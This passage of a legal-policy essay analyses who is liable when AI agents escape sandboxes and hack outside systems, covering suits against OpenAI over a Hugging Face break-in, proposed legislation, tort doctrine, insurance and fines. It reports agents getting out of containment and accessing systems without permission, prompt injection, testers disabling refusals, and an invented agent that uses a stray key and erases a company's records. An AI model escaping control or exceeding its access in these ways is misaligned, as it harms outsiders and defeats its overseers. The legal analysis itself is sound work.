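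The decision doesn't protect OpenAI. In July OpenAI both supplied the model and set its task, so it can't attribute the access to a separate user. If the person directing an agent is the one who accesses the computer, the decision could even help a plaintiff show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, though not that it intended to.

Hacking law is better suited to outsiders who use prompt injection. Someone who tricks a shop's agent into handing over customer records intends to get into those records and uses the agent as a tool, though finding that person is difficult.

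### The LASST suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue OpenAI, and in September the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided it was important that somebody sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST sued OpenAI's company and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September.

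LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST therefore doesn't have to prove that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face, because launching the agents might count as causing the access. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

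Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* that the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed under this California law as well. That ruling doesn't bind California state courts on the meaning of a California statute, and its facts were very different.

To prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under this section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST says OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer.

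How much section 1714.46 helps LASST depends on how a court reads it. The section bars the defence that the AI acted alone, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI could argue that "we didn't know" denies an element of the offence and so isn't the barred defence. LASST could reply that the company didn't know because it had left the agents to act alone, which makes the argument the same defence in different words. OpenAI's reading seems closer to the text, because a ban on one defence doesn't usually relieve a plaintiff of proving its case. But *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that LASST also argues OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack. If LASST can prove that, it will depend less on the section.

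LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue, since no agent is known to have broken into its systems. It brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices only if they have suffered an injury. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can count as an injury. OpenAI may still argue that these briefings were ordinary work for a group concerned with AI safety.

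LASST's suit asks for an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing its agents to do so. The word "knowingly" would limit the order just as it limits the statute, so a break-in that OpenAI failed to notice might not violate the order.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Dickinson Wright wrote on 9 November that OpenAI was fighting it and had pointed to its published technical report, its slowdown in development and a model it held back for failing its safety standards. These points may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they mostly concern what OpenAI did after the attack. No ruling has been reported.

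California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit against OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he accuses the company of letting agents enter outside systems without authorisation and of misleading the public about its safety. Bonta also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but as the state's lawyer he doesn't need to show that an agent harmed him. He also claims public nuisance, which concerns harm to a considerable number of people and so depends less on what OpenAI intended. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

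### Britain and Australia

A commentary on Mondaq argues that the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 wouldn't apply to a break-in like July's, because the Act refers to a "person" gaining unauthorised access, while an AI model is not a legal person and software can't form an intention.

Intention is a bigger obstacle than personhood, since a company is a legal person and prosecutors could charge it. The basic offence, in section 1, requires someone to make a computer perform a function in order to get access that they know is unauthorised. Section 3, on impairing a computer, allows for recklessness, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. British law therefore has much the same gap as the CFAA, because recklessness is enough for the harm but not for the unauthorised access.

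This could matter in practice, because the UK AI Security Institute's tests led to unsanctioned actions against outsiders. The institute deliberately opened a connection, but that does not mean it knew an agent would misuse it, so a prosecution on those facts looks unlikely. The commentary suggests that a British victim might have to sue for negligence, and raises the question of whether a company that expects such incidents to become more common can still call the harm unforeseeable.

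According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government found out from an email. The incident has since been used as evidence in California. Bonta cites OpenAI's access to non-public data on Australian government websites. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, also mentions the health database. Whitmer is one of the lawyers in that suit.

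Australian prosecutors would have one advantage over American ones. The basic offence of unauthorised access again requires intention and knowledge, but Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court attribute these to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Evidence of ignored warnings and hasty restarts would be directly relevant, but it might not be enough, because a culture can tolerate weak sandboxes without tolerating hacking.

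### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the CFAA to companies that never intended a break-in, with separate tests for operators and developers.

An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The operator would need to know only that it is running the agent, which nearly every operator does. It wouldn't have to intend the break-in, so the main obstacle in the existing law would be gone.

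Taken literally, this test is whether the agent was reckless. Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and ignoring it, and courts have no settled way to find that state of mind in software. Hawley's own explanation makes more sense. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, a shop would not be liable if a new kind of prompt injection succeeded against its refund agent, but it might be if it had ignored repeated warnings about that kind of attack.

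A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This is closer to negligence than to recklessness, because "had reason to know" includes a company that should have found out but didn't. Hawley has also described the standard in other ways. In the op-ed, he wrote of companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he compared AI developers to manufacturers that have to pay when a faulty product hurts someone. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) called this strict liability.

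The choice between these standards would affect the outcome of real cases. Nobody at Irregular knew about the open internet connection, so recklessness would be hard to prove. But a quick test would have found the connection, which suggests negligence. If an agent escaped from a well-built and closely watched sandbox through a flaw that nobody could have found, only strict liability would make the developer pay. OpenAI had earlier warnings before the July attack, so its conduct might meet any of the three standards.

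MeriTalk's account includes no definition of "reasonable safeguards". If the final law had none either, courts would probably weigh a company's precautions against its competitors' practices, the risk, and the cost of a better precaution. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did it. A jury would then have to decide whether a sandbox with one connected service was a reasonable safeguard. It might find that the sandbox was reasonable in early May but not by July, after OpenAI had seen agents use that service to reach the internet.

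The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Victims could presumably seek compensation through § 1030(g), since the bill makes developers civilly liable. But that section bars claims for negligent software design, and a claim that a developer omitted reasonable safeguards closely resembles one. Unless the bill changes or overrides the exclusion, developers will have an obvious defence when people harmed by their agents sue them.

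The senators' published description doesn't limit the bill to released products or exempt tests. A developer testing its own agent would also be an operator, so either legal standard could apply. But the bill couldn't be used to prosecute anyone for the July attack, because the U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### Objections to the bill

A company can't easily obey a law when it doesn't know what the law requires. Engineers disagree, for example, about whether a container provides adequate isolation, and a jury would judge the choice of isolation after a break-in, when the missing precaution looks obvious. This uncertainty matters more in criminal law than in a suit for compensation, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids.

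Defenders of the bill can answer that courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time. Congress could also reduce the uncertainty by giving partial protection from prosecution to companies that perform a short list of official checks.

Another objection is that the bill would treat accidents as crimes. Hawley defends it with the principle that "you are responsible for the damage you cause", but that is mainly an argument for compensation. It doesn't justify prosecuting a developer for failing to discover what its agent could do. Murphy has gone further and spoken of prison for the heads of companies that don't develop AI responsibly.

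The bill's supporters have a stronger argument for punishing recklessness. Criminal law already punishes people who knowingly put others at serious risk, such as reckless drivers, even if they hoped that nothing would happen. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the September hearing that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for humans to supervise in detail. If the law required proof that an operator knew about each break-in, the operators that supervised least would be the hardest to convict. A sensible compromise would be to require recklessness for a crime and only negligence for a civil claim, which would mean raising the criminal standard for developers.

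The bill could also discourage security research. Researchers who test whether a model can hack know that it may be able to, and they often have to switch off its refusals to get a useful answer. A university group or a small testing firm may decide the legal risk is too great. Developers might also avoid testing so that they know less about their models. The phrase "had reason to know" makes ignorance a poor defence, but a prosecutor could more easily prove a case against a company that had tested its model and recorded the results.

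Attacking your own systems, or someone else's with permission, isn't a hacking offence, and the bill wouldn't make it one. A tester could leave the model's refusals off and rely on the sandbox as the safeguard, so liability would arise only if the agent got out and harmed an outsider. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the CFAA. State attorneys general don't have to follow that policy, though, and could sue under this bill. The bill's sponsors would give up little by adding a similar protection for researchers who take proper steps to contain their agents.

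## Who pays for the damage under civil liability

Hacking law mostly punishes people who mean to break in, but civil law also makes people pay for accidents, so the victim of an agent's break-in can sue without proving that anyone intended it. American tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, offers several ways to sue. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today. Other scholars and some legislators would add product liability or strict liability.

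An invented case shows how they differ. A software firm builds a coding agent on another company's model and asks it to fix a bug. The agent looks for realistic data to test the fix. In a public code library, it finds a key that a courier company's employee published by accident, and it uses the key to run its tests on the courier's server. The tests begin by deleting old records, so they erase the courier's orders. The courier spends $30,000 investigating and restoring the server and loses $50,000 of business in the meantime. Shops that ship through the courier lose another $120,000 in sales.

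### Negligence and reasonable containment

To win a negligence claim, the courier must show that a breach of duty caused its loss, and that the link between the two was close enough (lawyers call this proximate cause). Juries usually decide whether there was a breach by weighing how likely the harm was, how bad it could be and what precautions were available. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent had a 1% chance of causing an $80,000 loss, and a list of approved network addresses would have prevented it for $300. The expected loss is $800, so the firm was careless to go without the list.

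Nobody knows P this precisely for agents. That uncertainty matters little when the precaution is inexpensive, like the connection test that was missing at Irregular, but it matters more when the only effective precaution is expensive, such as rebuilding a research cluster to guard against an undiscovered flaw.

The software firm would have a weak defence if it argued that most of its competitors don't use sandboxes either. Fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey used them, but *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) points out that courts have often held that an industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

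Causation can be a bigger problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that a victim may prove that a developer skipped a safety test and still lose, because nobody can show that the test would have changed what the model did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the defendant's carelessness made that kind of accident more likely. Claims about containment are also easier to prove than claims about training. An engineer can show that a network filter would have stopped the agent from contacting the courier's server, but could hardly show that another month of training would have made it leave the key alone. Lawyers will therefore probably focus on the filter, even where training was partly to blame.

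The courier still has to obtain the evidence, most of which is in the defendants' logs. When a model clearly misbehaves, Ramakrishnan would let a victim take the case to a jury with the malfunction as the only evidence. If a coding agent erased a stranger's records, for example, the jury could infer carelessness from the erasure itself.

### Unforeseeable routes to foreseeable harm

The developer may say that nobody could have predicted this chain of events, from a bug fix through a stray key to a courier's missing orders. Abungu argues that harm can be foreseeable even if the way it happened was not. Courts already reason this way about breach. If two people drive home equally drunk and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally negligent, because both created the same range of dangers. A common test for proximate cause is whether the injury was "of the same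 general nature as the foreseeable risk".

Under that test, the relevant risk is that an agent will enter a system it has no permission to use. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that this risk was unforeseeable.

Abungu also argues that developers shouldn't benefit from unpredictability they chose. They could build simpler models that people can understand, but they prefer complex ones that perform better. One objection is that opacity is intrinsic to complex systems, so nobody chose it. Abungu answers that developers chose the complexity, often knowing the risks. This answer is only partly convincing for agents. A simple decision tree can't fix software bugs, so the real choice was between an unpredictable agent and none. The argument is stronger for containment, because the firm could have kept the same unpredictable model and restricted where it could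 connect.

The courier can still lose under this principle. Judges in Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, and leave it to a jury later. New York judges examine it closely when deciding duty, so a claim can fail before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that courts like New York's accept that misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent is a foreseeable source of harm, but only for personal injury. Some courts also reject claims because the chain of events was too unexpected, even if the general danger was familiar.

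Developers may not rely on this defence much. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A jury would probably have less sympathy for a company that admitted it could not predict the dangerous system it released.

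### Purely financial losses

The shops lost $120,000, more than half of the total, and would probably recover none of it. American negligence law generally doesn't compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss without harm to the claimant's own body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had hired the boat could not recover for the time it lost. The shops are in much the same position because they depended on someone else's server.

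The courier has a better claim because the agent damaged something that belonged to the courier. If the lost orders count as damaged property, the courier can also claim the business it lost as a result. But courts have disagreed about whether erasing data damages property when the machine still works. The courier's claim would be even weaker if the agent had only copied the courier's private files.

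The rule is sensible because one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people. Without it, a developer could go bankrupt over an hour's outage at a popular service. But the rule produces odd results for agents. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. The developer would not have to pay under the rule, although a human fraudster would.

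His remedy is a new duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The duty has some precedent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the bank that had failed to supervise the fraudster, even though the loss was purely financial. The duty would seem to cover an agent that uses someone else's key to enter a server, so the courier might recover without having to win the argument over data and property. The shops probably still wouldn't, because the agent committed no wrong against them.

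### Defective products

Under product liability, the courier would argue that the agent was defective. The courier might say that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, such as one that blocks unfamiliar addresses by default, or that the developer knew its models used stray keys and failed to warn customers. Some forms of product liability are strict, but Ramakrishnan notes that the usual tests for defective designs and warnings are close to negligence in practice.

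Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that an AI chatbot was.

Even if every court accepted that agents are products, product liability would not cover most of the break-ins of 2026, because it applies only to products that somebody sells or distributes commercially. The courier could use it against the company that supplied the model, but Hugging Face could not use it over a research model that OpenAI was testing internally. Product liability also focuses a jury on the finished product rather than the company's procedures. OpenAI's mistakes in June and July included restarting hastily and failing to act on warnings, which are easier to describe as careless conduct than as defects in a model.

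Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims when those systems cause harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. That would settle the argument over whether AI software counts as a product. The sponsors present the bill as a way for parents and consumers to sue chatbot makers, and their summary doesn't address a third party harmed by a model that was never on sale.

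Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* explains that the European Union withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, which left victims with 27 sets of national rules plus the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must apply the revised directive to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

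These rules would solve several of the courier company's problems, but only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The company would therefore have to rely on national law, although a person could sue under the directive if an agent erased their family photographs.

### The case for calling advanced AI ultrahazardous

Some activities remain dangerous however careful people are. A company that blasts rock with dynamite may take every precaution and still send debris through a neighbour's roof, and American law makes it pay for the damage. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. Its developers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers remains even with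 reasonable care.

Under this rule, the courier would need to prove only that the agent damaged its server and what the damage cost. No jury would have to decide whether a container is an adequate sandbox. Porcaro would make the company that hosts the model and the company that uses it jointly and severally liable, so the courier could collect the full amount from either. He expects stiff financial penalties to encourage better safeguards, and thinks state legislatures could adopt the rule fairly easily.

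Porcaro admits that the argument is no "slam-dunk", because the doctrine has traditionally covered risks of physical injury and property damage. Another obstacle is that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use, and very many programmers now run coding agents.

Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability as a policy. A developer gets paid for only part of the good its model does, but it would have to pay for all the covered harm. It might then withhold useful abilities, for example by training a model to refuse security questions that defenders need answered. Supporters reply that governments could subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy wouldn't change the incentive to block a particular risky ability, and a subsidy for each ability would be very hard to administer.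 He also sees no clear line between abnormally dangerous abilities and ordinary ones. Finding flaws in simple code is useful to everyone and finding them in complex code is more dangerous, but a model that can do one may be able to do the other.

These objections are strong against a rule for every released model, but weaker against one limited to tests in which a company orders an agent to hack and turns off its refusals. Few organisations run such tests, so they are not in common use. A court could identify them from the company's own instructions, without classifying the model's abilities. The company also chooses the site and the precautions, as a blasting company does. Strict liability might discourage some useful safety testing, which would be a real loss, but it seems fairer than leaving the damage with a stranger who had no part in the test. A legislature would probably have to write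 the rule, since courts might not extend the doctrine to data.

Some scholars would instead treat the agent like an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed on the job. The courier could then argue that the agent was doing the firm's work when it erased the orders. Ramakrishnan objects that this approach would require a court to decide whether the agent behaved reasonably, rather than whether the people who built and ran it did.

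### Dividing responsibility

The developer is the most obvious target for a lawsuit, but a victim may also be able to sue the deployer. Customers whose data leaked could sue the company whose server the agent entered. The defendants can then make claims against one another. Steep (2026), in *Unlimited Liability*, calls businesses' position "genuinely alarming" because no clear doctrine yet divides the loss among the developer, the software vendor, the company using the tool, and that company's employee.

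Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to break down the question in a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He traces an AI system through five layers of human choices, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. At each layer he asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide responsibility. The table applies his layers to the courier's case, assuming the worst about each decision.

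| Layer | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Rewarded the model for finishing tasks, whatever route it took | Developer |
| Training and alignment | Left the model with a tendency to use keys it finds | Developer |
| Deployment | Gave the agent an open network connection and tests that delete records | Software firm |
| User's instructions | Asked for a bug fix without ruling out other people's systems | The firm's programmer |
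| Care after deployment | Ignored earlier reports of agents using stray keys | Developer and software firm |

The layers help a court list the relevant decisions, but Hilbert accepts that they don't produce percentages. They also leave out the courier's own mistake, because they cover only the AI system and the courier published its key without using AI. Most American states would reduce the courier's compensation in proportion to its fault.

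Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the software firm, 30% to the developer and 20% to the courier. The courier can recover $64,000 of its $80,000 loss. If each defendant owes only its own share, the firm pays $40,000 and the developer $24,000, and the courier gets just $24,000 if the firm goes bankrupt. If they are jointly and severally liable, the courier can collect the whole $64,000 from the developer.

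Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US hazardous waste cleanup law, which can make one polluter pay for the whole cleanup when nobody can tell how much of the damage each polluter caused. Once a foreseeable harm has occurred, he would also require companies to prove that they had taken adequate care, because the evidence is inside systems that outsiders can't examine. These changes would help victims a great deal, but they could also make a rich developer pay for a small deployer's carelessness. The deployer would then have less reason to be careful, unless the developer could recover the money from it.

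### Contracts and downloadable models

How the companies then split the cost depends largely on their contracts. Terms that make the customer responsible for the AI's mistakes, like those Dickinson Wright described, would let the developer refuse to share the cost with the software firm. If the contract includes an indemnity, the developer might even demand that the firm reimburse it. Many software contracts also cap the supplier's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. A firm that paid $5,000 for the model might then recover no more than that from the developer, however much it paid for the damage.

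The terms don't change what the developer owes the courier, and an indemnity is worthless if the deployer can't pay. The terms therefore matter most when the deployer is solvent and has little bargaining power. They push the cost towards the deployer, which makes some sense because the deployer controls the agent's network and credentials, but they do so even when the damage was caused by a model fault that the deployer had no way to find.

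The software firm could avoid these terms by downloading a model whose weights are public and running it on its own machines. The developer would then have no logs of what the agent did and no way to shut it down. Ramakrishnan observes that this makes it harder for a victim to prove which model caused the harm, which gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, at least, a court can hold a careless decision to release the weights against them.

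Product liability may not apply if the developer gave the model away without a commercial motive. If it does apply, it can extend to everyone in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unfair to impose it on a hobbyist who merely built the model into a free application. Someone may have removed the model's safeguards before the firm downloaded it, and it isn't clear how liable the original developer should be in that case. The firm that ran the agent is the easiest defendant to identify, because the courier can trace the connection to its network.

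### What insurers will cover

If the courier has cyber insurance, its policy would typically cover the investigation, data restoration and some of the lost income, regardless of who was at fault. The insurer could then sue the software firm or the developer to recover what it paid, so making a claim may lead to a lawsuit even if the courier doesn't want one.

The software firm is more likely to be uninsured. General liability policies pay for injuries and for damage to tangible property, and under the standard American wording, electronic data isn't tangible property. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The firm would need a cyber or professional liability policy that covers harm to outsiders, and would have to check it for AI exclusions too.

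This risk is hard to price because insurers normally rely on past claims, and few of those involve agents. Ramakrishnan adds that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can hardly foresee them all, let alone insure against them. A deployer's containment is easier to assess. An insurer can ask whether the agent runs in a sandbox, which addresses it can contact and how long its credentials last, and charge accordingly. A fault in a popular model is harder to insure, since it could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Hilbert points to pooled insurance and to the American fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries as ways to spread such losses.

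### Victims who don't sue

Victims who haven't noticed a break-in, like the two that Anthropic reached, often depend on the developer to tell them. AI companies have disclosed many of these incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Liability can make this worse, because a developer's investigations can become evidence against it in civil as well as criminal cases. Proof that the developer knew about a danger can also expose it to punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but concludes that it is inadequate alone for this reason, and that governments also need the power to check what developers are doing before harm occurs.

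Civil liability also leaves a gap for small losses. The administrator who had to clean up thousands of agents' edits on DseWiki lost time and patience, but a lawyer would cost more than any likely award. Victims can sometimes combine their claims in a class action, but that works best when many people have suffered the same harm, and agents tend to affect scattered organisations in different ways.

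Some victims with large losses still choose not to sue. According to The Indian Express, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he had no plans to take OpenAI to court, although he told CBS that he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable. A company may have good commercial reasons to avoid suing a partner or supplier. But if it doesn't sue, no judge will order the developer to hand over its records, and later victims will have no ruling to cite.

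### State suits based on consumer protection

State attorneys general can sue even when no victim is willing to. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced what it calls the first state-led suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its risks and suppressing internal warnings. The complaint combines claims under the state's consumer protection statute with common-law claims, which PureSource News lists as including negligence, product liability and public nuisance.

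The Florida case is relevant mainly because it seeks to hold Altman personally liable for alleged "reckless and willful conduct"; it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not containment. Petrin (2026) notes that AI harm to outsiders can also lead to claims against a company's directors and officers, including derivative claims, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. An executive who ignored warnings about a sandbox could face a derivative claim even if the victim never sued.

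California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI concerns containment, and Reuters calls it the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta confirmed the suit in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that his office calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

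Bonta's case resembles a negligence claim, but consumer protection law lets him avoid the arguments over duty and financial loss. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight during tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he can prove this, he won't have to show which precaution would have stopped them. The approach is weaker against a company that has made no such promises. A developer with an equally bad sandbox that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, although the public nuisance claim could still apply.

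Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. A lawsuit gives the state stronger powers to obtain OpenAI's internal records, which could help other claimants if they become public.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he is also seeking financial penalties. None of these remedies would pay for Hugging Face's repairs.

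## Whether fines would improve containment

Many victims of an agent's break-in never sue, because they don't know about it or because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. Regulators can fine a company even if no victim sues, so they can punish failures that never reach court. But fines would improve containment only if companies expected a failure to cost them more than preventing it.

### When fines and safety rules work better than lawsuits

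The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Both the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it affect that choice. A company with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $10 million fine faces an expected penalty of $1 million.

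Becker shows that if offenders cared only about the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught), the cheapest policy would be to save money on inspectors, catch few offenders and fine them enormously. This works less well on offenders who like to gamble, because a small chance of a huge fine deters them less than a large chance of a modest one. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

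Lawsuits have some of the same weaknesses. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four things that decide whether liability or a safety rule works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns all of these except the running costs into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best *x* for society is the one that minimises *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the company instead minimises

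*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that the victim sues, *y* is everything the company owns, and min(*h*, *y*) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, the company owns $40 million, and half of victims sue. The company will take only as much care as if the harm were $20 million.

A safety rule works even when no one would sue, because an inspector checks the precaution itself. But the regulator in Shavell's model can't tell which companies are risky, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and riskier ones too little. Rules work better than liability when lawsuits are rare, when companies couldn't pay for the harm, or when the companies are similar, and liability works better otherwise.

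Often the best policy is to use both regulation and liability. The threat of a lawsuit makes the riskiest companies do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability. But if lawsuits are too rare or defendants too poor to pay damages, adding liability doesn't improve on the rule alone.

One reason to govern AI agents with rules rather than liability is that many victims are scattered, unaware or unwilling to sue. A large developer can pay for an ordinary break-in but probably not for a catastrophe. The best argument for liability is that OpenAI's engineers know their own network better than any inspector could. But Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't. An agency that received incident reports from every developer might know better than any one of them how often agents escape.

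A fine can punish either the breach of a safety rule or the containment failure itself. Like a lawsuit, a fine for a containment failure depends on someone discovering the failure. But the state can raise the fine to make up for failures it doesn't discover, whereas compensation is ordinarily limited to the victim's loss.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer could spend $20 million a year on better containment and cut its yearly chance of a containment failure by 10 percentage points, say from 15% to 5%. If it conceals a failure, there is a 50% chance that someone discovers it. How large must the fine be for the spending to pay for itself?

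The better containment prevents one failure every ten years on average, and the developer would have been fined for only half of those failures. If the fine is *F*, the containment therefore saves the developer an average of 0.10 × 0.50 × *F*, or 5% of *F*, each year. For that saving to reach $20 million a year, *F* has to be $400 million.

The table applies the same 5% to some actual maximum fines, on the generous assumption that a regulator could impose the full amount for every failure it discovered.

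| Penalty | Maximum | Worth spending each year to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $150,000 |
| EU AI Act, company with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $15 million |
| Fine needed in the example | $400 million | $20 million |

The state fines are hundreds of times too small, and they punish things like failing to report an incident or follow a published plan, rather than containment failures themselves. EU regulators can fine companies that don't tell people they are dealing with an AI or don't label AI-generated content (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026), but neither rule has much to do with containment. Fines under the proposed Kill Switch Act would reach $400 million after 20 days at the highest rate, but that rate is for violating the emergency provisions,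 so a developer that shut its model down promptly after a break-in could avoid it.

Small fines could still make cheap precautions worthwhile. Suppose that testing whether a sandbox can reach the internet costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance of a failure by five percentage points. A fine of $800,000, which is within California's maximum, would justify the test. This check was missing at Irregular. Small fines are less likely to justify a more expensive precaution, such as rebuilding a research cluster.

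Whether fines would improve containment depends heavily on how likely regulators are to discover concealed failures. If they found 90% of them, a fine of about $222 million would be enough, but if they found 10%, it would have to be $2 billion. Better logs and inspections can therefore partly replace a larger fine, and they are less likely to bankrupt anyone.

The developer would also have other reasons to avoid a failure, so the statutory amounts alone understate its incentives. If each discovered failure also cost it $100 million in repairs, lost customers and compensation, the fine could drop to $300 million.

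If the developer spends $20 million to reduce the expected number of failures by 0.1, society benefits only if the average failure does more than $200 million of harm. If the typical break-in costs its victims $1 million, the spending is a waste, and so is a fine that forces it. Supporters of very large fines have to argue that a small chance of disaster makes the average loss much higher than the typical one. For example, if one failure in a hundred did $20 billion of damage, that alone would bring the average to $200 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so nobody can calculate the right fine with much confidence.

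### Evidence from other fields

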